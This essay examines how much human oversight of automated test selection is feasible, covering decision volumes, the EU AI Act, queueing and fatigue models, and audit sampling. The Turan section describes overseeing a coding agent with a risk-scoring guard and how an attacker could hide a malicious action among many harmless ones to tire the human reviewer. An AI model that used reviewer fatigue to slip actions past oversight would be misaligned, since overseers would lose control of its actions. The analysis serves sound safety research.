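# Human control over automated test selection: how much oversight is feasible when decisions outnumber what people can review

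## What automated test selection decides and what human control could mean

Developers rerun regression tests after changing a program to check that what worked before still works. Large programs accumulate thousands of these tests. Many companies rerun them through continuous integration (CI), the practices and tools for merging code changes often and testing each one automatically. When there are too many tests to run them all on every change, a company may use test selection, in which software chooses the tests to run for a given change and skips the rest. Test prioritisation orders the tests so that the most useful run first, and if time runs out, the tests at the end of the queue don't run.

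Each decision to skip a test means going without the evidence that test would have provided. Selection software makes these decisions far faster than people can read them, yet people remain responsible for the program that ships. It is therefore an open question what form human control over the software can take.

### One change and 10,000 tests

Suppose an online shop has 10,000 regression tests, each taking six seconds, and 20 machines to run them on. A full run takes 50 minutes. A developer edits the function that calculates shipping charges and submits the change (Meta's engineers call this a diff; others call it a pull request). The selector, the program that chooses which tests to run, scores each test by estimating the chance that it would fail on this change. It might base the score on the files the change touches, the tests that exercise those files and the tests that failed after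 similar edits. A test of the checkout total scores high, while a test of the password-reset e-mail scores close to zero. The selector runs the 1,000 highest scorers, which takes five minutes, and skips the other 9,000. A prioritisation tool using the same scores and a five-minute limit would leave the same 9,000 unrun.

One small edit has produced 10,000 decisions. At 1,000 changes a day the shop would reach a billion decisions in 100 days, and the largest companies, Google among them, do test on that sort of scale. Nearly all the skips will be right. Suppose a skipped test has, on average, a one-in-a-million chance that it would have failed. That makes 0.009 missed failures per change, or nine a day among nine million skips. Each may be an escape, a fault that gets through because the selector skipped the test that would have caught it. (The number of escaped faults would be somewhat lower,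 since one fault often breaks several tests and some of those may have run.)

| | The test would pass | The test would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selector runs it | Six seconds spent, a pass in the log | Fault found, a failure in the log |
| Selector skips it | Six seconds saved, no result | Fault missed, no result |

The selector can run a test needlessly or skip one it should have run. A needless run uses machine time, appears in the log and adds to the bill. Because a wrong skip produces no test result, it looks the same in the records as the millions of correct skips. It comes to light only if the fault is exposed by a later, fuller run of the tests (a backstop run), by another developer's change that happens to trigger the same test, or by a customer who pays the wrong shipping charge.

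This encourages the people in charge to cut tests, because they can easily see what they would save by cutting the 1,000 tests to 800, but not what they would lose unless they go looking. A selector that learns from test results has the same gap in its data, because skipped tests produce no results.

### Four forms of control

People could control such a system in at least four ways, and arguments about "human oversight" often slide from one to another without notice.

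The most literal form of human control is to approve every decision. The developer would read the 9,000 proposed skips before they took effect and reject any that looked wrong. With a list that long, the developer may be tempted to approve everything with one click, without reviewing it.

People have less to review if they approve only flagged decisions. The selector, or a rule added to it, passes unusual cases to a person (escalation) and decides the rest automatically. In the shop, any change to payment code might go to a test engineer, along with the tests that scored just below the cutoff. But if the selector wrongly gives a test a score near zero, the test isn't flagged and nobody learns of the mistake. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, treats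 reliance on such handovers as a common mistake. A system may register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for passing the case on.

People can also set the rules for test selection and audit the outcomes instead of reviewing each decision. In the shop, they would fix the budget of 1,000 tests, name the tests that must always run, and decide how often to run all 10,000 as a backstop. They would also set the minimum acceptable recall, the share of real faults that the selected tests catch. Afterwards, they would run an audit sample of the skipped tests to estimate how many faults escaped. This way, people have to consider a dozen settings and a few measured rates, and the number of settings does not grow with the number of decisions.

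Finally, people can stop the system or withdraw it from part of the code. Test selection has an unusually good safe state, which is to run every test, but keeping that option available costs money. If the shop had cut its 20 machines to two once the selector was working, a full run would take more than eight hours per change, and few managers would order one. People also need a reason to intervene, and since wrong skips leave no trace, that reason will usually have to come from an audit.

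Two well-known human tendencies affect oversight of test selection. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Automation bias is following an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or failing to act because the system raised no alert. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes these as errors of commission and errors of omission. Errors of omission are the main risk in test selection, since wrongly skipping a test raises no alert.

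### Explanations that nobody has time to read

Strandberg, Frasheri and Enoiu found no earlier work on the ethics of AI-powered test selection when they wrote *Ethical AI-Powered Regression Test Selection* (2021). They doubt that adding explanations, the usual remedy for an opaque system, is enough. Developers and testers can hardly take responsibility for what a selector does if they cannot see the reasons for its decisions. An explanation solves this for one decision, but every decision adds another explanation. If the operator cannot keep up, the system as a whole can remain opaque even though every part of it is explained. In the shop example, the developer who edited the shipping function would receive 9,000 explanations for skipped tests.

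Logging has the same problem. Strandberg and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose what to log and in how much detail. They recall the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. It produced so many error messages that its operators stopped noticing them, especially since they could not trace the messages to any documentation.

In one of the three researchers' examples, a selector should raise the priority of an excluded test after a week, but a programming error makes it wait a month. Testing gets worse, yet no single skip looks odd. A reviewer reading individual decisions would have little chance of finding the bug, but would see it quickly in a plot of how long tests go without running. The example therefore supports auditing over case-by-case approval, although the researchers do not put it that way.

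They also raise the issue of fairness when several projects share the same test machines, because a tool built to choose good tests then also divides resources between departments whose interests may conflict. Who sets the tool's rules therefore matters as much as whether anyone checks its output.

The paper ends with ten questions for the people who build or use these tools. The most useful for control are these:

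- How are humans in control of the tool?
- Who is responsible if it underperforms?
- Does anyone monitor the effect of its decisions, for instance on test coverage?
- How do the people affected learn what it decided?
- What does it do to human performance?

Reviewers cannot answer the question about monitoring from the logs of the tests that ran. Strandberg and colleagues offer no answers. Their two-page paper discusses a fictional tool, inspired by a real one from 2014, and contains no data. Their claim about opacity is plausible but still needs testing on systems in use, as they suggest.

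Findings from other fields give some support to the doubt about explanations. An EDPS briefing cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of software. When the software was wrong and gave a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. The briefing also cites work in which explanations reduced over-reliance, mainly when the task was hard and the explanation was simple. None of these studies involved thousands of explanations at once.

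### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act sets out in detail what a human overseer should be able to do. It requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

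Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It requires approval of individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must verify each match before anyone acts on it. Critics sometimes read the article as requiring a person behind every decision, but legislators could have written that rule for all systems if they had wanted it. The text better supports reading control as a set of powers that people hold over the system, which can be real even if people seldom use them. An organisation running millions of decisions could then comply by watching for anomalies, keeping every output reversible and maintaining a stop procedure that works.

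The power to override a decision is of little use to someone who does not know which decision to override, and awareness of automation bias does not tell them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for mandating awareness and for placing that duty on the provider, the company that builds the system. The bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, with its own workloads and routines. They add that the duty will be hard to enforce, since proving that an overseer was biased often requires a correct answer to compare with, and many oversight decisions have none. This is less of a problem in test selection, because anyone can check whether a skip was right by running the test, which takes some machine time.

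Article 14 does not yet apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

Even when the article does apply, it probably won't cover most test selection. The European Commission's *Article 6* provides two routes into the high-risk class. Either the system is a safety component of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment (or is such a product itself), or it serves one of the uses in *Annex III*. That list covers eight areas, including biometrics, employment, credit scoring, border control and the courts, but not the choice of software tests. For the product route, the recitals of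 the 2026 regulation exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, service efficiency or the non-safety side of quality control. The shop's selector falls outside both routes. A selector for an infusion pump's software is less clear-cut, because its maker might well intend it to reduce risks to patients, though a tool that chooses tests would not ordinarily count as a component of the pump. For test selection, the article is therefore mainly a detailed standard that a company could adopt voluntarily.

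### Whether people can do what oversight asks of them

The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. Drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, the briefing lists four conditions: the overseer needs a means of intervening, access to the information that matters, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. It adds further conditions, including enough time for review.

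Its example from Poland shows what happens when the conditions are not met. Between 2014 and 2019, the public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the formal power to change the result. But they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. On a charitable reading, oversight failed because of these working conditions and could work under better ones. An organisation can hire more reviewers, train them and protect those who disagree with the machine.

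The EDPS concedes that hiring more reviewers does not scale to millions of decisions a day, and it allows people to review a sample in high-volume settings. It notes that this review comes after the decision has taken effect, when harm may already have happened, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. It recommends representative samples, with heavier sampling where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare, and quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that a person set to monitor such a system in real time "has been given an impossible task".

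The objection about lateness matters less in testing than in welfare or policing, because a wrongly skipped test doesn't hurt customers until the code ships. A team that releases weekly can still catch the fault with an audit or a backstop run the day before release. If it releases every hour, the audit comes too late, and the briefing's worry applies in full.

Green goes further, arguing that better conditions will not make case-by-case oversight work. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts on government algorithms and grouped them by the role they give people. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green finds the same two flaws throughout.

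The first flaw in policies that require human oversight is that people cannot do what the policies ask. Any nominal human involvement satisfies a rule against solely automated decisions. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. American judges regularly overrode risk scores to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and London police judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that having a human reviewer makes a faulty system look safe and shifts blame from the leaders who bought it to the clerk who reviewed its output.

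Much of Green's argument would still stand even if some of these studies proved wrong. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making them. If managers trust a system only if people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. Green proposes institutional oversight instead of case-by-case review. An agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, show by experiment that any human role it plans works, and monitor the results after adoption. The public, or a body answerable to it, would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

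Green wrote about courts, police and welfare offices, so the argument needs some adapting for test selection. It depends on how much human discretion a decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved. Where the need for discretion is low and the algorithm has earned trust, Green accepts decisions made primarily or solely by the algorithm, and warns that too much human involvement could lower their quality. Choosing tests for one change looks like such a case, because whether a test would fail is a question of fact and tests, unlike defendants, have no claim to individual consideration. People need discretion at a higher level, to decide how many missed failures a company will tolerate and whose tests get machine time.

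But this trust has to come from measurement. If nobody has shown that an algorithm is reliable, Green's default is that people decide. In the shop, that would mean running all 10,000 tests or a list that engineers drew up themselves.

There are fair objections to Green's argument. The evidence is mixed. Green reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their algorithm's errors, and calls it an open empirical question how good human oversight could become. Public approval also has no exact equivalent inside a company, where the closest thing is the consent of the teams whose code the selector tests. And institutional oversight still depends on people. Somebody has to read the monthly escape rate, and after two years of reassuring figures that person may read it no more carefully than the developer read the list of 9,000 skips.

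These positions are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, and does not object to people monitoring a system as a whole. The EDPS puts most weight on real-time review but also wants regular audits, and Article 14 combines powers over single outputs with powers over the system. All of these positions would have someone monitor how the system performs in use. They disagree about whether having a person judge single cases adds further protection, and a selector with nine wrong skips in nine million is about as hard a case as that person could face.

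## How many decisions people can review: calculations and models

The number of decisions alone can rule out some forms of human control. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a test scheduler on three months of Google's data. In each testing cycle, the scheduler decides whether to run early any test or build that recent changes might have broken. The data covered 120 billion of these decisions, one per test per cycle.

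### A time budget

At ten seconds per decision, barely long enough to read a test's name and glance at the change, reviewing all 120 billion decisions would take 333 million hours. A full-time reviewer works about 520 hours in three months (13 weeks of 40 hours), so Google would need about 640,000 reviewers. A team of ten could review 1.9 million decisions, or 0.0016% of the total. The ten seconds is a guess, but even at one second per decision Google would need 64,000 people.

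Even a large staff can review only a small share of decisions when the volume is high enough. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when the company had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That works out to 0.16 seconds of a reviewer's time per post. If each review took ten seconds, the reviewers could read 1.6% of the posts.

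The workload is much smaller if people review only what went wrong. In Google's three months, 7.7 million of the 120 billion pairs were failures, and these came from about 20,000 distinct breakages, each caused by one faulty change. Spending ten minutes on each breakage would take 3,300 hours, or the work of six or seven people. Spending an hour on each would take 39 people.

| What people review | Number in three months | Time for each | Full-time reviewers |
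|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to run or skip | 120 billion | 10 seconds | 640,000 |
| Failing results | 7.7 million | 10 seconds | 41 |
| Distinct breakages | 20,000 | 10 minutes | 6 or 7 |
| Settings of the scheduler | 12 (assumed) | 1 day | Less than 1 |

Whether human review is feasible depends on what people review: single decisions, the rules that produce them, or their consequences. Decisions increase faster than breakages. If a company doubles both its tests and its changes, it has four times as many decisions but perhaps only twice as many breakages.

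But people can review 20,000 breakages only because machines have already found them. Google later runs all the affected tests anyway, and other software works out which change caused each failure. A company that never ran the tests it skipped would have no list of breakages to review. Reviewers also see each breakage only after the faulty change has joined the shared code.

The list of blamed changes can be wrong, but it is short enough for people to check. Google's engineers checked more than 250 of these changes by hand and found that the software had identified the wrong change in five cases. A second program meant to catch such mistakes had missed two of the five. Kondareddy and colleagues estimate that measuring this second program's accuracy properly would take at least 5,000 hand checks. At ten minutes each, two people could finish them in three months.

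### Queues near full load

A time budget adds up hours as if work arrived evenly, whereas flagged cases come in bursts. Take a test engineer at the online shop who can decide 60 flagged cases an hour, one a minute on average. If cases arrive at random, the mean time from flag to decision is

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

At 54 cases an hour, the average delay is ten minutes. At 59, it is an hour. Nine per cent more work makes the delay six times as long because the engineer has only one spare minute an hour to catch up after a burst of cases, instead of six. At 60 cases an hour, the average delay has no upper limit. At 66, the engineer falls six cases further behind every hour and ends an eight-hour day with a backlog of 48.

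A company cannot plan to use all of its reviewers' time, because developers would then wait hours for a review and press for the check to be removed. Keeping reviewers busy for no more than 85% of the day raises the number needed to handle Google's breakages only slightly, from six or seven to seven or eight.

The simple formula assumes that review times vary in a particular way, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general result from queueing theory:

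mean wait before review = load / (1 − load) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time

Load is the share of capacity in use, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. The simple formula is the case where c² equals 1, plus the time the review itself takes. If every review took exactly a minute, c² would be 0 and the wait would halve. If a few flags led to long investigations and raised c² to 4, the wait at 54 cases an hour would grow from 9 minutes to 22.5.

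Bartolucci and Vivo apply this to work that software drafts and people check, where the same people must repair any errors they miss. With ordinary numbers, their formula can give longer waits even when the average time per change falls. Suppose a team picks tests by hand, spends an average of ten minutes per change, and receives 5.4 changes an hour when it can handle six. With c² at 1, changes wait an average of 90 minutes. A selector then cuts the work to a two-minute check, but 4% of checks miss a fault that takes the team three hours to repair. The average time per change falls from 10 minutes to 9.2, but the mean wait rises to almost six hours because everything else queues behind the occasional three-hour repair.

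They also derive how a reviewer should behave when the queue is long. Each minute spent on one case delays all the others, so a reviewer trying to limit total losses will check only the riskier cases and spend less time even on those. A company that adds flags without adding reviewers should therefore expect less scrutiny of each flag, even from people who are doing their job well and are neither lazy nor tired. The result is purely mathematical, and the model treats a whole team as one pool of hours, so it doesn't capture the common situation where everything waits for two senior engineers.

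*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-stakes fields, proposes setting a hard cap on total review time in advance, such as 100 hours a week, with reviewers taking cases in order of entry. The cap protects the quality of each review but doesn't help with the cases that don't fit. The paper's second route, which relies on identity checks, also has limited capacity and can form a queue. In test selection, teams can handle the excess cases more simply by running the tests in question.

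### How many systems one person can supervise

Instead of counting cases, one can count machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, asked how many robots one person can operate and called the answer fan-out:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person needs to restore that performance. A robot that runs alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help has a fan-out of ten, meaning one operator can manage ten such robots, because helping the other nine takes the 27 minutes that the first can run alone.

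The formula assumes that the robots are alike and work independently, that they ask for help one at a time, and that the operator knows which one to turn to. It also treats interaction effort as fixed, although Olsen and Goodrich themselves say it grows with the number of robots because the operator has to remember the state of each.

Experiments support the general idea that one person can run more machines when the machines are more autonomous and their surroundings are easier. They give less support to the exact numbers. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find targets in a maze with 18 simulated robots available. On average, people kept 1.5 of the simplest robots active at once, 2.9 of those that could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 of those that planned their own path. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the average for the path-planning robots rose to 9.1.

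Predicting the number in advance has proved harder. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) gave 12 people teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The teams did best with four to six robots, but none of the four prediction methods tested, including Olsen and Goodrich's, predicted this consistently. This was partly because neglect time depended on the operator as well as the robot. People with only two robots kept interfering with them, so measurements taken with two robots overstated how much attention the robots needed.

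The basic formula also leaves out the time that drones spend waiting for their operator. When *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added this time, predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was going on. Capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where people stepped in only for exceptions. The formula is best read as an upper limit, though designers still use it as a starting point. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, used a version of it to choose fleet sizes. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of the interactions took about five seconds and the rest took between 38 and 51, which gives nine to twelve drones per pilot.

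Fan-out, the number of selectors one person can supervise, is appealing for test selection because it doesn't depend on how many decisions the selectors make. An engineer who spends two hours a week checking each team's selector, and can safely ignore it for the other 38, could supervise 20 selectors that together make billions of decisions. But it is hard to know whether ignoring a selector is safe. An operator can see that a robot has driven into a tree and stopped, whereas a selector whose recall has slipped from 95% to 70% still produces lists of tests that look the same as before. Until somebody measures what the selector misses, its neglect time (how long it can be safely ignored) is unknown, and the estimate of 20 has no basis.

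### False alarms when faults are rare

Escalation is supposed to spare people from reviewing ordinary cases. How many it spares them depends mostly on prevalence, the share of all cases that are real faults. Kondareddy and colleagues report an imbalance of 40,000 to 1 in their training data, so we assume one breakage in 40,000 cases. We also assume that the flagging system catches 85% of breakages and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy cases.

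Out of 40 million cases, 1,000 are breakages. The system flags 850 of them and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the roughly 40 million healthy cases, which is 400,000. Reviewers therefore see about 470 false alarms for every real breakage. At ten seconds per flag, they spend about an hour and twenty minutes on healthy cases for each breakage they find.

A 1% false-alarm rate across all 120 billion decisions produces 1.2 billion flags. Reviewing only the flagged decisions would need 6,400 reviewers, compared with 640,000 to review every decision.

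Better recall hardly helps, because a system that flagged every breakage would still raise 400 false alarms for each one. The false-alarm rate matters more, and it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.002% to produce only one false alarm per breakage found.

The 85% recall comes from Google, but the 1% false-alarm rate is an optimistic assumption. Google's model finds 85% of the breaking changes when it may select 25% of all tests, and nearly all of the selected tests turn out to be healthy. That makes the false-alarm rate about 25%, which raises the 470 to almost 12,000. (Google's recall also counts changes, not single tests, so using it here is a simplification.) The paper also gives inconsistent figures for prevalence. In one place it puts newly broken tests at 0.0001% of cases, or one in a million, which would also raise the 470 to almost 12,000, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

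Google can tolerate such a ratio because computers handle its flags. When the model wrongly flags a healthy test, a computer runs it, the test passes, and no one has to look at it. The ratio is a serious problem only if a person examines each flag. Human review makes sense for a welfare claim or a medical scan, where judging the case takes a lot of work and somebody has to do it. When it is unclear whether a test can be skipped, running it takes less effort than asking an engineer and gives a more reliable answer, although some tests fail at random. People are more useful for investigating failures that have already occurred, or for deciding questions that no test run can settle, such as whether a team may permanently drop a slow test.

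### A reviewer who tires

All these calculations assume that the reviewer's skill is constant. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. The paper considers a coding agent, an AI program that runs commands and edits files. A guard scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100, and actions that score below a threshold go ahead while the rest wait for a person.

Turan assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake the guard can make. Escalating a safe action carries a penalty of 1, for the annoyance. Letting through an action that needed approval carries a penalty of 5, and letting through one that should have been blocked carries a penalty of 50. Escalating an action that should have been blocked also carries a penalty of 1. With penalties this uneven and a reviewer who never errs, escalating almost everything gives the lowest total penalty.

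Then the reviewer gets tired. After ℓ escalations, the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

In this model, a reviewer with capacity C is perfectly reliable for the first C cases. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further case until it reaches a floor of 20%, 40 cases later. For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is always right on the 25th case, right 60% of the time on the 45th, and right 20% of the time from the 65th onwards.

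Turan ran this on 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous to some degree, and varied the threshold:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three rows, escalating everything is worse than escalating less. One more case early in the day moves every later case one place down the curve, and the 40 cases on the slope each lose two percentage points of reliability, or 0.8 of a correct judgement in total. The extra case is therefore worth escalating only if it is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as the average case on that slope. The best policy still escalates 80 or 90 cases, far beyond the reviewer's capacity, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous cases, while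 every dangerous case the guard lets through is missed.

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, when the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalates 26%, the attack doesn't reach that success rate until about 100 harmless actions. Attackers seldom target test selection, but one large refactoring that triggers hundreds of flags in a morning would tire the reviewer in the same way.

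Turan says that the shape of the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. This is easy to check, since averaging the formula over 125 cases gives a reviewer with a capacity of 25 a miss rate of about 52%, close to the 57% in the table. Nobody measured the two-point slope or the 20% floor on real people, and the model allows no breaks. A gentler slope with a higher floor would shrink the penalty for escalating too much. But real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so more danger could get through than in the model.

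The data are also limited. One person labelled the 125 actions after choosing them to be hard. To see whether reviewers agree on what is risky, Turan had a language model play three characters (one cautious, one pragmatic, one strict about compliance) and found moderate agreement, 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure does not measure agreement among human reviewers, and the fatigue calculation does not use it.

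Turan also limits the argument to judgements with no objective answer. Where the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with bank fraud, Turan advises measuring the person and the machine against it and using the better one. Test selection mostly belongs to this second group. Turan's idea that escalations draw on a shared supply of attention still applies, so a rule that looks cautious ("when in doubt, ask an engineer") can lower the quality of every answer the engineer gives. Whether people really tire along such a curve has to be tested by experiment.

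### Choosing which cases people see

Turan took both main elements from earlier research on learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Early versions compared the machine's likely accuracy with the person's on each case and ignored workload, so if one expert was the most accurate on every case, the best policy was to send that expert all of them.

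*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for dividing cases among experts who can each handle a limited number. The method estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case, then assigns the whole batch to minimize the cost of errors within those limits. Errors can have different costs, so a missed fraud can count for more than a blocked customer. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods. This gain is useful but far smaller than the gap in the time budget, where decisions outnumber what reviewers can handle by a factor of thousands.

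*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds fatigue to the model of the human expert. The simulated expert warms up, peaks, and then declines along an S-shaped curve as cases accumulate. In one set of trials, experts started at 70–90% accuracy, peaked at 80–100% and could sink to 40–50%. The system counts the cases the expert has already handled, so it can send a hard case to a fresh expert and handle a similar one automatically later in the day. On four sets of images, it beat methods that assume the expert's accuracy stays constant, whatever share of the work the machine took on. As with Turan, the fatigue is simulated. The researchers took the form of the curve from psychological studies and drew its parameters at random from ranges they had chosen, so the comparison shows that planning for fatigue helps if real fatigue follows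 a similar pattern.

These methods help only where a person is sometimes right when the machine is wrong. This research provides no evidence that an engineer can look at a single skipped test and tell whether it would have failed.

Work on content moderation also accounts for the queue of posts awaiting review. Lykouris and Weng object to fixed thresholds, such as sending every post with a middling risk score to a person, because the number of such posts and the number of reviewers on duty change from hour to hour. Their rule admits a post for review only if the loss that review would avoid outweighs the delay to other posts, which is estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. Reviewers therefore see fairly ordinary posts when the queue is short, but only those where review matters most as it grows. The rule did considerably better than fixed thresholds in simulations, although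 Lykouris and Weng assume that human reviewers are always right.

Lykouris and Weng also address a gap in the selector's data, which in moderation is the posts that nobody reviews. Choosing cases purely for their present value widens this gap. They therefore admit some posts to the review queue mainly for what the system will learn from the answer, with at most one of these waiting at any time so that they don't crowd out the ordinary work.

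## What rerunning a sample of skipped tests can show

A skipped test has no result, so the only way to learn whether the skip was a mistake is to run the test later. A company can do that for every skipped test, in a backstop run like those at Google and Facebook, or for a random sample of them. Results from the tests that did run are a poor guide to what the skipped ones would have found. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) describes a set of automated checks that never ran on 144 of 895 broken builds (compiled versions of a program), but ran on all except one of 972 acceptable builds. If a check in this set caught 80% of the broken builds it ran on, it would catch only 67% of all broken builds, so anyone looking only at completed checks would overrate it.

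### How large a clean sample has to be

Suppose a company picks n skipped tests at random, runs them, and all of them pass. If a share p of all skipped tests would have failed, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that leaves even a 5% chance of such a clean sample solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

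p ≈ 3/n

If the company reruns n randomly chosen skipped tests and none fails, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate among its skipped tests is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

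The online shop skips nine million tests a day, and each takes six seconds to run:

| Clean reruns | Highest plausible failure rate | Missed failures a day at that rate | Machine time for the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 5 hours |
| 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 225 | 200 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 9 | 5,000 hours |

A sample of 3,000 skipped tests could all pass when rerun even if the selector were missing thousands of failures a day. Ruling out a rate as low as Google's one breakage in 40,000 cases takes 120,000 reruns with no failures. The shop would need three million to confirm the rate of one in a million that it hopes for. That is three days of its normal testing, or about 3% of the test bill if it spreads the reruns over three months.

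Machines rerun the skipped tests, and people look only at the failures. If one in 40,000 skipped tests would have failed, a sample of 120,000 would turn up about three failures, which an engineer could investigate in half an hour at ten minutes each. Reviewing the same 120,000 skip decisions by hand at ten seconds each would take 333 hours.

However, a sample with no failures is likely only when the true rate is well below the upper limit. If the rate is one in 40,000, 95% of samples of 120,000 will contain at least one failure. One failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Measuring the rate to within about 20% takes around 100 failures, which means four million reruns if the rate is one in 40,000.

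The formula also assumes that the n results are independent, and skipped tests often aren't. One faulty change can break 200 tests at once. If the selector runs just one of them, it catches the fault, yet the other 199 still count as wrong skips in the audit. The shop could avoid this by picking changes at random and running every test the selector skipped for them, so that each change counts as one result. If it checked 300 changes this way and found no missed faults, it could conclude that faults escape from at most 1% of changes, but the check would take 2.7 million reruns.

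The result can depend heavily on the unit counted. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's software for identifying which change broke a test was right for 99.54% of failing tests, but only 77.37% of the changes it blamed were at fault. The first figure is higher because a correctly blamed change that breaks hundreds of tests counts hundreds of times in it and only once in the second, while wrongly blamed changes tend to be blamed for only a few test failures.

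### Sampling risky cases more heavily

Most skips are so safe that the company learns very little from rerunning them. It can sample risky skips more often, as long as it corrects for this by weighting each failure by one divided by its chance of being sampled. A failure then counts as ten if its group was sampled at 1 in 10, or as a hundred if its group was sampled at 1 in 100.

Suppose the shop's selector has deteriorated, and an audit of one day's skips finds this:

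| Group | Skips | Chance of selection | Reruns | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code and tests just below the cutoff | 1 million | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Everything else | 8 million | 1 in 100 | 80,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The estimate is 220 missed failures. Without the weights, scaling 13 failures in 180,000 reruns up to nine million skips would give 650, which is too high by a factor of about three.

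Sampling risky code more heavily gives engineers more real escapes to learn from. A uniform sample of 180,000 would have found only four or five of the 220. But the heavier sampling doesn't make the estimated total more precise here, since the standard error is roughly 105 with either design. The single failure found in the large group counts for 100, so finding one more or one fewer there would change the estimate by nearly half. The estimate is most precise when the chance of selection rises with the square root of the failure rate. Here that means sampling the risky group about three times as heavily as the rest instead of ten times, which would lower the standard error to about 91.

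Every skipped test needs some chance of being rerun. If the team never samples a group because everyone considers it safe, weighting the other results can't correct for the omission, and the selector's most confident mistakes are likely to be in that group.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. When an audit reruns skipped tests, even a little flakiness can hide the real failures among random ones. Suppose one rerun in 1,000 fails at random, and one skipped test in 40,000 would really have failed. Rerunning a sample of 120,000 skipped tests would then produce about 120 random failures and three real ones.

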